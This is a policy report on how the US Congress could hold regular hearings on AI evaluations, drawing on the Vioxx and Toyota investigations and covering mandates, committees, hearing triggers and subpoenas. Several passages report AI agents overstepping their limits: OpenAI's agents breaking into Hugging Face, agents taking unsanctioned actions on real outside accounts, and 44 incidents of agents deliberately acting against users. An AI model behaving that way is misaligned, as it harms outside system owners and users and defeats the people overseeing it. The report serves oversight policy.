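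David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had spent nearly three years studying Vioxx with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group. The study covered 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who took Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Graham concluded that nobody should take the drug at high doses. He testified that his managers pressed him to change this conclusion, and that he softened it because he feared the data would otherwise never come out. He also explained that the FDA office that approved a drug later decided whether to act against it, while his own office could only advise.

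The FDA's acting head responded to Graham's coming testimony by calling him a maverick who had ignored agency procedures, according to news reports that the committee's chair, Charles Grassley, cited at the hearing. FDA managers had also tried to discredit Graham by making anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group, according to a Washington Post story summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

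Besides Graham's testimony, the committee's published record includes 69 exhibits totaling about 750 pages, many of them internal documents from Merck or from people suing it. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford medical researcher who had read them all, testified that in 1997 Merck scientists had discussed trial designs that would exclude people with weak hearts so that the heart-attack problem would not show. One scientist feared that Vioxx patients might have more heart attacks if the trials also excluded aspirin, and that this would "kill the drug". AI evaluations can have a similar flaw. Making little effort to elicit a model's capabilities, like choosing unusually healthy patients for a drug trial, can produce a reassuring result that is a poor guide to ordinary use.

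Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, "staunchly defended" the way the company withdrew the drug, according to CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004). Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that Merck had acted within a week of receiving the new data.

Graham's best-known claim was that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He estimated this by applying the added risk measured in two Merck trials to the number of people who had used the drug over five years. An earlier report on the Kaiser study, which compared Vioxx with a rival drug, had put the number at nearly 28,000.

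The higher estimate depended on how well the trials represented ordinary patients. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart, in which case VIGOR would have exaggerated the danger of Vioxx. Graham said that most serious scientists did not believe this. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who testified beside him, noted that VIGOR had excluded many of the patients most at risk, so an estimate based on it could be too low. Graham's study passed peer review and appeared in the *Lancet* in 2005 with almost the same range, but the estimate still rested on these assumptions.

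At the hearing Graham compared the toll to two to four airliners falling from the sky every week for five years. His comparison counted each case of heart disease as a passenger, although he thought only 30 to 40% of those patients had died. His figures imply roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths, or about one airliner a week. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reported that he had put the harm at up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes, but in his spoken testimony Graham had credited that figure to another doctor, Eric Topol.

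A senator also asked Graham to name other drugs that needed a closer look, and he named five. Two, Bextra and Meridia, later came off the market for safety reasons. Another, the cholesterol drug Crestor, is still in wide use. An insider who is right about a matter he has studied for years can be less reliable when a member asks him to go beyond it.

Few senators could check any of this. Hatch complained that they had only eight days' notice. Three of his staff, including a doctor and a lawyer, had spent several days on the documents and read less than a third of them. A court order prevented them from making copies. Senator Don Nickles said the bundle was thicker than the Bible and that he would not be reviewing it.

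### From the Vioxx hearing to published trial results

Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007. Before then, the FDA mostly had to negotiate label changes with drug companies, and for Vioxx this took 22 months from the day the agency received the VIGOR results. The act let the FDA order safety changes to labels and require companies to study a drug further after approval.

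It also required companies and other sponsors to register most trials beyond the earliest stage and to post summary results in a public database, generally within a year of finishing. At first, sponsors had to post results only for FDA-approved drugs. This is the closest precedent for a hearing that helped make test results public by law. AI developers have no comparable federal duty to publish their evaluations.

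The hearing was one of several causes of the reforms. In June 2004 New York's attorney general had sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for hiding unfavourable trials of an antidepressant in children, and the company settled by agreeing to post its results online. That September the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing trials that researchers had not registered in advance. A 2006 report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, also called for stronger FDA powers. The law that let the FDA collect fees from drug companies was about to expire, so members of Congress could attach their reforms to a bill that had to pass.

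In May 2007 two outside researchers, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, used the results GlaxoSmithKline had posted after its settlement to report a higher risk of heart attacks with the company's diabetes drug Avandia. They could not have raised the question without that data. The FDA later decided the danger was smaller than it had first appeared.

A duty to publish also needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the *Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of about 4,200 trials covered by the law. The FDA had not fined any sponsors. Congress also did not adopt the reform that Graham, Psaty and Singh all wanted, a drug-safety office independent of the officials who approve new drugs.

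### Toyota and the demonstration that came too early

In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and killed four people. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota later recalled millions of cars because of floor mats and sticking pedals, but some drivers and safety campaigners also suspected the electronics. In these cars, sensors in the pedal replace the cable to the engine. They send two signals to a computer, which compares them and opens the throttle.

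On 23 February 2010, David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, told a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that he had found a way to defeat this check. He had connected the two signal wires to each other and then to a power supply. The engine raced, and the computer did not record a fault. ABC News had broadcast his demonstration the day before.

Toyota hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to examine Gilbert's method. Exponent got similar results in cars from other manufacturers, and argued that the demonstration required someone to cut into the wiring and make several specific connections that were very unlikely to occur by accident. Both sides had a financial interest, since Toyota was paying Exponent and Gilbert had received money from a safety consultant whose clients included lawyers suing Toyota. Members had no neutral test to help them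 decide between the two.

Congress asked for an investigation into unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, brought in engineers from NASA, who spent ten months analysing more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and exposing cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous high-speed cases. NHTSA concluded that floor mats and sticking pedals were the only known defects, and that many drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

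Ray LaHood, the transport secretary, announced categorically that there was no electronic cause. NASA's engineers had been more careful, writing that failing to find a fault did not prove the system was safe. They described a pair of sensor faults, much like Gilbert's, that could in theory open the throttle without triggering a warning, but they found no sign in repair records that this was happening on the road.

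A lawsuit reopened the question in 2013. Michael Barr, a software expert for people injured when a Camry crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, had studied Toyota's code for longer than NASA had. He testified that a small memory error could disable the part of the software that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safeguards would not reliably catch it. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the memory had a particular kind of error protection. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could add punitive damages. But nobody has shown that this error occurred in the car that crashed. The verdict meant that jurors found the explanation more likely than not, a lower standard than most engineers would accept.

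House investigators had also obtained an internal Toyota presentation from July 2009 that claimed the company had saved more than $100 million by negotiating a limited recall over floor mats. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about the mats and the sticking pedals. The documents were firmer evidence than Gilbert's demonstration because they pointed to misconduct that prosecutors could later establish, whereas the fault he drew attention to remains in dispute. A broad car-safety bill stalled in 2010, but a 2012 transport law included some of its ideas, such as higher fines.

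A committee could easily repeat this mistake with AI. When a researcher gets a model to do something alarming in front of members, the demonstration usefully shows that the behavior is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use or whether competitors' models would do the same. A committee planning such a demonstration could first have a neutral evaluator try to reproduce it.

### What the Boeing and Vioxx investigations had in common

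Both committees had internal documents, which mattered more than anything a chief executive said at the hearings. They also had help from people with inside knowledge. Graham could explain which FDA office had the power to act on a safety warning, and whistleblowers sent the transportation committee material such as a Boeing survey of employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure".

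Both cases also required long investigations. House staff worked on Boeing for a year and a half. The Senate hearing on Vioxx came together in weeks, but it drew on Graham's three-year study and on documents lawyers had gathered for lawsuits. Finally, in both cases Congress had a bill it was going to pass anyway. In the Boeing case it was a spending package, and in the Vioxx case it was the renewal of drug-company fees.

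These three cases cannot establish a rule. They are famous partly because so many people were hurt, and a disaster that large tends to produce whistleblowers, documents and new laws whether or not a committee does its job well. The Toyota investigators also had internal documents and capable staff, but got much less from Congress. Other hearings may have had all the same advantages and achieved nothing. Researchers need far larger samples to separate the effect of a hearing from the effect of the disaster that prompted it.

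A regular hearing on AI evaluations would have to get some of these advantages without a disaster. The bill may be the easiest, because Congress passes a defence policy act every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Company documents would be harder to get. Lawsuits had already made many of Merck's papers public, and Boeing handed over its records after two crashes, while its best-selling plane was grounded worldwide.

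## Giving regular hearings a mandate, a committee and a schedule

Congress can commit to regular hearings on AI evaluations by passing a law or changing a chamber's rules, or a committee chair can decide to hold them. The hearings also need a committee and a schedule. January 2027 is a convenient time to settle these questions, because the House will then adopt its rules for the next two years and new chairs will take over committees in both chambers.

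### A law, a chamber rule or a chair's choice

A statute lasts longest. The law on Federal Reserve testimony, for example, binds every Fed chair until Congress repeals it, whichever party holds the majority. But a statute has to pass both chambers, and the president ordinarily has to sign it. President Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried in November 2026. He might object less to a duty to testify than to new safety standards. Supporters could attach such a duty to the annual defence policy bill.

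A statute also binds witnesses more firmly than it binds Congress. It could require the head of CAISI to send a written report and testify twice a year. But if the committee never scheduled the hearing, a court would be very unlikely to order one, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedures.

A House rule needs only a majority of the House, and the president has no say in it. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats, Lau and colleagues report, so they could adopt one without Republican votes.

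Since 2009, the House has required each of its standing (permanent) committees to hold at least one hearing every 120 days on waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement in the programmes it authorises. Two further requirements depend on what auditors find, and the Committee on House Administration's *Committee Rules* restate both. The committee must hold a hearing in any session in which it receives a disclaimer of an agency's financial statements, meaning that auditors could not get enough evidence to judge them. It must also hold one on any programme it authorises that GAO lists as at high risk of waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. The House therefore already requires some hearings at fixed intervals and others in response to auditors' findings.

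Older guides cite these requirements as paragraphs (n), (o) and (p) of clause 2 of House Rule XI. In January 2025 the House's rules resolution, *H. Res. 5* (2025), inserted a new paragraph (n) on electronic voting, which moved the requirements to (o), (p) and (q). At least one House committee's 2025 rules still cite 2(n) for its fraud hearings.

The requirements are hard to enforce. Each committee has to list these hearings in the activity report it submits by 2 January of every odd-numbered year, according to the *House Rules and Manual*, so outsiders may have to wait two years to find out whether a committee complied. If a committee breaks certain House rules while handling a bill, a member can raise a point of order, a formal objection that can send the bill back to committee, according to the Congressional Research Service. A missed fraud hearing involves no bill, so a member would probably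 have nothing to object to. The requirements are also easy to satisfy, because a committee could count almost any critical hearing about a federal programme as its fraud hearing. A rule on AI evaluations would have to be more specific about the subject and the witnesses, for instance by requiring testimony from CAISI and at least one independent evaluator.

If GAO added the federal testing of AI models to its high-risk list, the committees that authorise the testing would have to hold a hearing on it. But the list covers federal programmes, so the hearing would mostly be about how well CAISI runs its tests, and members would have no particular reason to ask OpenAI or Google about their results.

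House rules last for one Congress, although each new House usually readopts most of them. The House can also pass a separate order, which has the force of a rule but is not part of the standing rules and normally expires after two years. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) describes a separate order that required every standing committee except Ethics to hold a "Member Day" hearing, at which any representative can testify. The House could pass a similar order requiring hearings on AI evaluations in 2027 and 2028, then add the requirement to the standing rules if the hearings proved useful.

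The Senate's rules carry over from one Congress to the next, so a Senate requirement would last longer, but it would be harder to adopt. Opponents can usually hold up a resolution until 60 senators vote to end debate, and Democrats will have 56 seats. Ending debate on a change to the standing rules takes two-thirds of the senators voting.

A committee chair can announce a series of hearings without anyone's permission, but the next chair can drop it, as happened with the FITARA scorecard. Leaders can also choose a format that leaves little to check later. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other guests. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of the forums. They had urged Schumer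 at the time to hold public hearings.

A House chair who wants to make a firmer promise can ask the committee to write the hearings into its rules. The House lets each committee interpret its own rules, so the main penalty for breaking the promise would be embarrassment.

| Mandate | How long it lasts | Who has to agree | What happens if a committee ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Until Congress repeals it | Both chambers and, ordinarily, the president | Officials may still owe Congress a report, but a court is unlikely to order a hearing |
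| House standing rule | Two years, usually renewed | A majority of the House | The committee's activity report could reveal the omission, if the rule requires the committee to list the hearings |
| House separate order | Two years, unless the next House repeats it | A majority of the House | Members can complain, but have no obvious remedy |
| Committee rule | Two years | A majority of the committee | The committee itself decides whether to do anything |
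| Chair's choice | As long as the chair wants | The chair | Nothing |

The quickest way to begin would be for the House to adopt an order in January and for a willing Senate chair to hold hearings. After a hearing or two, supporters would have a better idea of what a statute should require, and could seek one that obliges officials to report and testify.

### What the pending bills would send to Congress

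The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, would give Congress the most information about test results. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company that released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

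Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI. In it, the secretary would summarise and analyse the test results on questions such as whether models could serve as weapons, copy themselves or deceive the people running them. The secretary would update the recommendation at least once a year for the life of the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

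A yearly summary would help a committee but would leave out much of what members need to question a particular developer. Under the bill, the companies taking part would receive the formal report on each set of tests, but the department would not have to send those reports to Congress. Much of the testing would be classified, so the public might see little of the evidence. The bill also does not require anyone to testify, or any committee to hold a hearing when the yearly update arrives, so members could ignore the update as they can ignore the Pentagon weapons tester's annual report.

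The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records only that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, while The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) relies on private auditors rather than the government testers in the Senate bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues. It would require model cards (another name for system cards), plans for managing risk, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. It would also replace separate state rules with a single national standard. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act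 to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), does not mention testimony or regular reports to Congress.

According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the audit reports would go to an under secretary and would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That exemption alone would not keep the reports from Congress, because the Act does not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress. A committee could ask the under secretary for the reports and use them to prepare a hearing.

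The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed no further action by early September. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. More incident reports would give a committee more occasions to call a hearing, but the reported changes do not include a duty to testify.

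Obernolte and Trahan had earlier released a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act turns one part of it into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors could add a hearing requirement when they reintroduce it. S. 2938 would need only one more sentence, requiring the official in charge of the testing programme to testify about each yearly update within 60 days, before a named committee in each chamber.

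### A new committee or the existing ones

Three Democratic senators proposed a Senate select committee on AI in autumn 2026. A select committee deals with one subject, and a chamber usually creates it by resolution, often for a limited time. Ruben Gallego wrote to Senate leaders in September, as his office explains in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He did so after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit and warned that companies were rushing to build systems that could improve themselves, according to the same document. Ben Ray Luján followed on 24 September and John Hickenlooper in November.

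Luján made the fullest case for a Senate select committee on AI. AI affects national security, energy, financial markets, employment and several other subjects, and each belongs to a different committee. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports Luján's argument that task forces and caucuses have helped members learn but cannot build expertise or sustain oversight. Luján wanted the new committee to hold hearings and coordinate existing committees' work without replacing them. He did not propose a membership or a detailed jurisdiction, which other senators would fight over.

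The best argument for having a select committee review evaluation results is that the same members and staff would see them every time. A senator who has heard a developer explain three sets of tests is more likely to notice when the company has dropped a test from the fourth.

Hickenlooper (2026) also described the committee as a "constant spotlight on AI" that would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. This partisan argument made sense in a letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader. It would be a poor argument to use on Republicans, and a resolution to create the committee would probably need at least four Republican votes.

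The House could model an AI committee on its select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The Speaker can appoint up to 24 members to that committee, 11 of them in consultation with the minority leader. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas but cannot send bills to the floor, and it must report its findings and recommendations by the end of 2026. A similar AI committee would take no legislation away from existing committees, and a report deadline would force its members to reach conclusions. But the House created the China committee for one Congress and had to re-establish it for the next, so an AI committee would also need a new vote every two years.

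*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes the Maryland Democrat's proposal to create a joint committee with members from both chambers, give existing committees a stronger oversight role, and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until it closed in 1995. A joint committee would let developers and evaluators testify once to both chambers. It would need only one expert staff, which matters because few people can interpret an evaluation and also want to work for Congress. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that such a body can learn its subject well but can come to favour the industry.

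A joint committee is the hardest to create, since both chambers have to agree on its powers and members. Van Hollen, its most prominent supporter, lost the Senate leadership race on 1 December, when Democrats re-elected Schumer. Schumer has not said whether he favours a joint committee.

Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". He had an interest in protecting his committee's jurisdiction, as do the incoming Democratic chairs. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, did not immediately endorse the idea either. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Some future committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel by November, according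 to Semafor reporting that Lau and colleagues cite.

The existing committees are still a good option because they can start in January with staff they already have. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees CAISI's parent department and handles technology bills. If its members heard in March that developers were withholding results, they could write a disclosure requirement by the summer, whereas the China committee could only recommend one.

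The problem with using the existing committees is that several can claim the subject. S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee, and Senator Maggie Hassan is planning a Homeland Security Committee hearing on AI risks. If each committee holds its own hearing, developers may answer the same general questions several times without anyone comparing their evaluation results with the previous ones.

Congress could avoid most of this by naming one lead committee in each chamber. The two committees could take turns holding hearings, as the banking committees do with the Fed, and members of other committees could send in questions. Commerce is the obvious choice in the Senate, while the House would have to choose between the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. If Congress later created a select or joint committee, it could take over the hearing schedule and the past testimony. Waiting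 for that committee before holding any hearings would probably waste most of 2027.

### Fixed dates, new releases and triggers

Hassan's hearing is the clearest current example of a hearing that follows an event. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, and she says one of its first hearings in 2027 will focus on AI risks and ways to improve safety. She had asked GAO to investigate how people could misuse AI, and GAO's investigators got four widely used systems to produce plans for terrorist attacks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

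The report gives Hassan public attention and a neutral witness who can explain the tests. But GAO did its testing in the spring of 2026 and finished the audit in October, so members will be discussing results that are most of a year old. Google has already responded that GAO tested earlier models. If Hassan holds only one hearing, nobody will be scheduled to ask the companies in the autumn what they have changed.

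Fixed dates solve the problem of follow-up. Evaluators can time their reports for the hearing, and developers cannot complain that they had no time to prepare. March and September would suit Congress well. The committees that write the defence policy act usually do so in late spring or summer, and negotiators finish it near the end of the year, so members could act on each hearing. But the public could use a model released in April for five months before Congress questioned its developer, and a company could plan a release for the week after a hearing.

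There are too many major releases to hold a hearing on each one, though doing so would deal with both problems. If just the companies behind the four systems in the GAO report (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI) each released a major model every three months, there would be 16 releases a year, and that is probably a cautious assumption for 2026. One committee would need to hold a hearing about every three weeks, including during recesses, and two committees doing the same would hold 32 hearings a year.

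Staff would also have too little time to read the evidence, as happened to Senator Hatch's staff before the Vioxx hearing. Congress would have to define a major release, too. A developer could avoid a hearing by presenting a large improvement as a minor update, and a committee could waste a hearing on a model that had changed little except in name.

A written notice for each release would be more practical. The developer would send the committee its system card with a short summary of changes since the last model, and staff would save their questions for the next scheduled hearing unless something looked urgent.

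Triggers are for the urgent cases, and they have to be narrow. S. 2938 shows how easily a definition can become too broad. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes any loss of control, which in turn includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Ordinary chatbots do that every day when they write 300 words after a user has asked for 200. A committee could start with two triggers:

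- A model gains access to an outside computer system without the owner's permission, whether during a test or in ordinary use.
- The developer, CAISI or an independent evaluator concludes that a model has crossed a danger threshold that the developer had published in advance.

A danger threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer has said it will add stronger safeguards. Developers write these thresholds themselves and usually decide when a model has reached one. If crossing a threshold automatically led to a hearing, a company would have one more reason to decide that its model had fallen just short. The second trigger therefore also counts outside testers' judgement. This is only a partial remedy, because those testers may depend on the developer for access.

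A trigger should also be hard for a chair to ignore. The committee's rules could require a written account from the developer within two weeks and a hearing within 45 days, unless the chair and the ranking member both agreed to cancel it. House rules already allow quick hearings, since the chair can shorten the week's notice for good cause if the ranking member agrees, and committees can meet while the House is in recess.

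The events of 2026 provide a rough test of this design. A March hearing would probably have been too early to cover the UK AI Security Institute's spring result, when a version of GPT-5.5 solved the institute's simulated network, but the September hearing would have covered it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the first trigger would have required a written account by early August and a hearing by early September. The committee could have combined that hearing with the scheduled one, or met in August if members thought the danger was urgent.

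Other cases might also have triggered hearings. Luján's letter also cited tests by the UK institute in which models took unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations. To limit the number of hearings, the committee could cover all triggers from the same six weeks in one hearing, which would have meant two or three hearings in 2026.

The GAO report concerned models giving dangerous help to users who asked for it, so it would have set off neither trigger and would have waited until March 2027. The delay would probably have done little harm, because GAO found that the details in the attack plans were not new and many were already on the internet.

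## Getting the evaluation results before the hearing

Developers publish some evaluation results on their websites and have never shared others outside the company. Committee staff can download the public ones in an afternoon. To get the others, they have to learn that a document exists, find out who holds a copy, and make a request that is hard to refuse.

### What results exist and who holds them

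System cards are the easiest source of results to get. They can run to hundreds of pages, but the developer decides which tests to describe and in how much detail. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models more broadly. In October 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report, the section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. A member who hears that METR reviewed the report should ask which parts.

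Developers have many more results than they publish. They test models repeatedly during training, and a system card may leave out tests of earlier versions, tests that staff abandoned, and logs of what an AI agent did when a test went wrong. Boeing's simulator result was also unpublished, and investigators found it only because they had the company's internal documents.

Independent evaluators see some of this material when a developer lets them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access "unprecedented", so other evaluators have presumably had less. The risk report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's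 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers date from August 2024, when its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. The government has published some of the results, including joint tests with the UK institute and a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In early August 2026 it introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, whose parameters were still unclear in mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Chuck Schumer then demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI testing for all senators. A committee can ask the Commerce Department for CAISI's unpublished reports and for its agreements,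 which should show what the testers were allowed to see.

The UK AI Security Institute also gets access to some models before release and publishes some of its findings. According to a letter from House Democrats (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during cybersecurity tests. Congress cannot compel the institute to hand over an unpublished report, but a committee can subpoena any American developer that received a copy.

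GAO can test a public chatbot without the developer's permission. It tested covertly for the report Senator Hassan requested and got attack plans within 12 hours, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). But it can't covertly test models that a company uses only internally.

### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the main disclosure law for frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

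SB 53 also creates records that the public doesn't see. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The state can pass incident reports to the federal government, so a committee could request them from California as well as from the company.

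New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. On 3 September 2026, lead sponsors of state frontier AI laws called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. Six days later, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

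Neither these state laws nor any federal law requires a developer to send its full test results to Congress, and the pending bills would only partly change that. On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed a White House commitment that describes "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). A committee can still use the commitment by asking each company that signed for its auditor's findings. A company could legally refuse, but refusing would be awkward.

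### From a polite letter to a contempt vote

Committees usually start with a voluntary request and become more forceful if the company stalls.

| Step | Who can take it | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with questions | Any member | Bad publicity at most |
| Private briefing | Any member can ask | Bad publicity at most |
| Document request | Usually the chair, for the committee | The chair can threaten a subpoena |
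| Transcribed interview | Committee staff, with the witness's agreement | The committee can subpoena the witness for a deposition, which is compulsory and under oath |
| Subpoena | A committee or subcommittee, or its chair where the rules allow | The committee can vote to recommend contempt |
| Contempt | The full House or Senate | Prosecutors or a court decide what follows |

A briefing is quick and lets engineers speak more freely, but it usually leaves no transcript, so nobody can prove six months later what the company said. A transcribed interview provides that record, and staff can spend hours on a single test instead of the five minutes a member typically gets at a hearing.

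Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone. Senate committees set their own rules, and some require a committee vote or the ranking member's consent. The minority party usually cannot issue a subpoena by itself, so the change of control in January matters greatly to Democrats who wrote to AI companies in 2026.

Three Supreme Court cases set the main limits on congressional subpoenas. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Senate was investigating a former attorney general, and his brother, an Ohio banker, ignored its subpoenas. The Court held that the Senate could compel a private citizen to testify because Congress needs information to legislate and people do not always volunteer it.

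*Watkins v. United States* (1957) concerned a union organiser who told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to name people he believed had left the Communist movement. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating or how the questions were relevant. It also held that Congress cannot expose people's private affairs merely to expose them.

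In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), House committees had subpoenaed a president's financial records from his accountants and banks. The Supreme Court created a stricter test for a president's personal papers, which would not help an AI company. But it also repeated that every congressional subpoena needs a valid legislative purpose, and that law enforcement is not one.

A committee can meet this standard by writing down its purpose at the start, such as deciding whether federal law should require developers to disclose their safety tests. It should also check that the subject falls within its jurisdiction. Senator Josh Hawley, for instance, investigated OpenAI through a subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. If the dispute reached a court, OpenAI's lawyers might argue that the company's training records are unrelated to those subjects.

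Lying to Congress can be a crime even when the witness isn't under oath. Perjury carries up to five years in prison, and so does knowingly making a materially false statement in an authorised committee investigation. The second offence covers written answers. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees. A letter from members acting on their own is probably not part of a committee investigation, so a false reply may carry no such penalty. A misleading but literally true answer is generally not perjury.

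Enforcing a subpoena can take longer than the gap between two regular hearings. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the head of the classified-advertising website Backpage, for documents about how the company screened adverts for sex trafficking. He refused, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court. A judge ordered him to comply that August, and the company then turned over large numbers of documents. An AI developer that fought for as long could release several new models before a committee saw the results for the first.

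A criminal case can take even longer, and may never produce the documents. The committee investigating the attack on the Capitol subpoenaed Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, in September 2021. He went to prison in July 2024, long after the committee had closed. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a Democratic House that voted to hold an AI executive in contempt in 2027 would depend on the Trump administration to bring the case. A statute lets the Senate sue a private company directly, as it did with Ferrer, and the House can also vote to go to court.

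Companies will object that evaluation records contain trade secrets. A committee can reject that objection, but it usually negotiates. A developer might let staff read documents in a supervised room, black out passages, or hand the documents over on the understanding that the committee will discuss them in a closed session. House rules forbid releasing evidence from a closed session without the committee's consent. But the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, so a company has to rely partly on their restraint.

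Some evaluation records could also help an attacker, for example by describing an unfixed software flaw. Members seldom need this detail, because they can judge a hacking test from the score, the version of the model and the testers' access.

### The requests to OpenAI after July 2026

Within weeks of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress had tried several of these steps, though apparently not a subpoena.

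House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI about how rigorously it secured and monitored its testing environments. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 House colleagues sent the company a longer letter with 23 questions and 33 follow-ups. They asked OpenAI to answer by 24 August and to publish its logs of the incident.

Many of the questions called for a date, a number or a document, such as when the agent had reached the internet and how many times in the past year an internal model had gone beyond its authorised limits. Another was how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous abilities, and who had made the decision. Others were easier to evade, such as whether OpenAI would "commit" to guardrails that guaranteed no repeat. That question was likely to get either a promise that nobody could keep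 or no answer.

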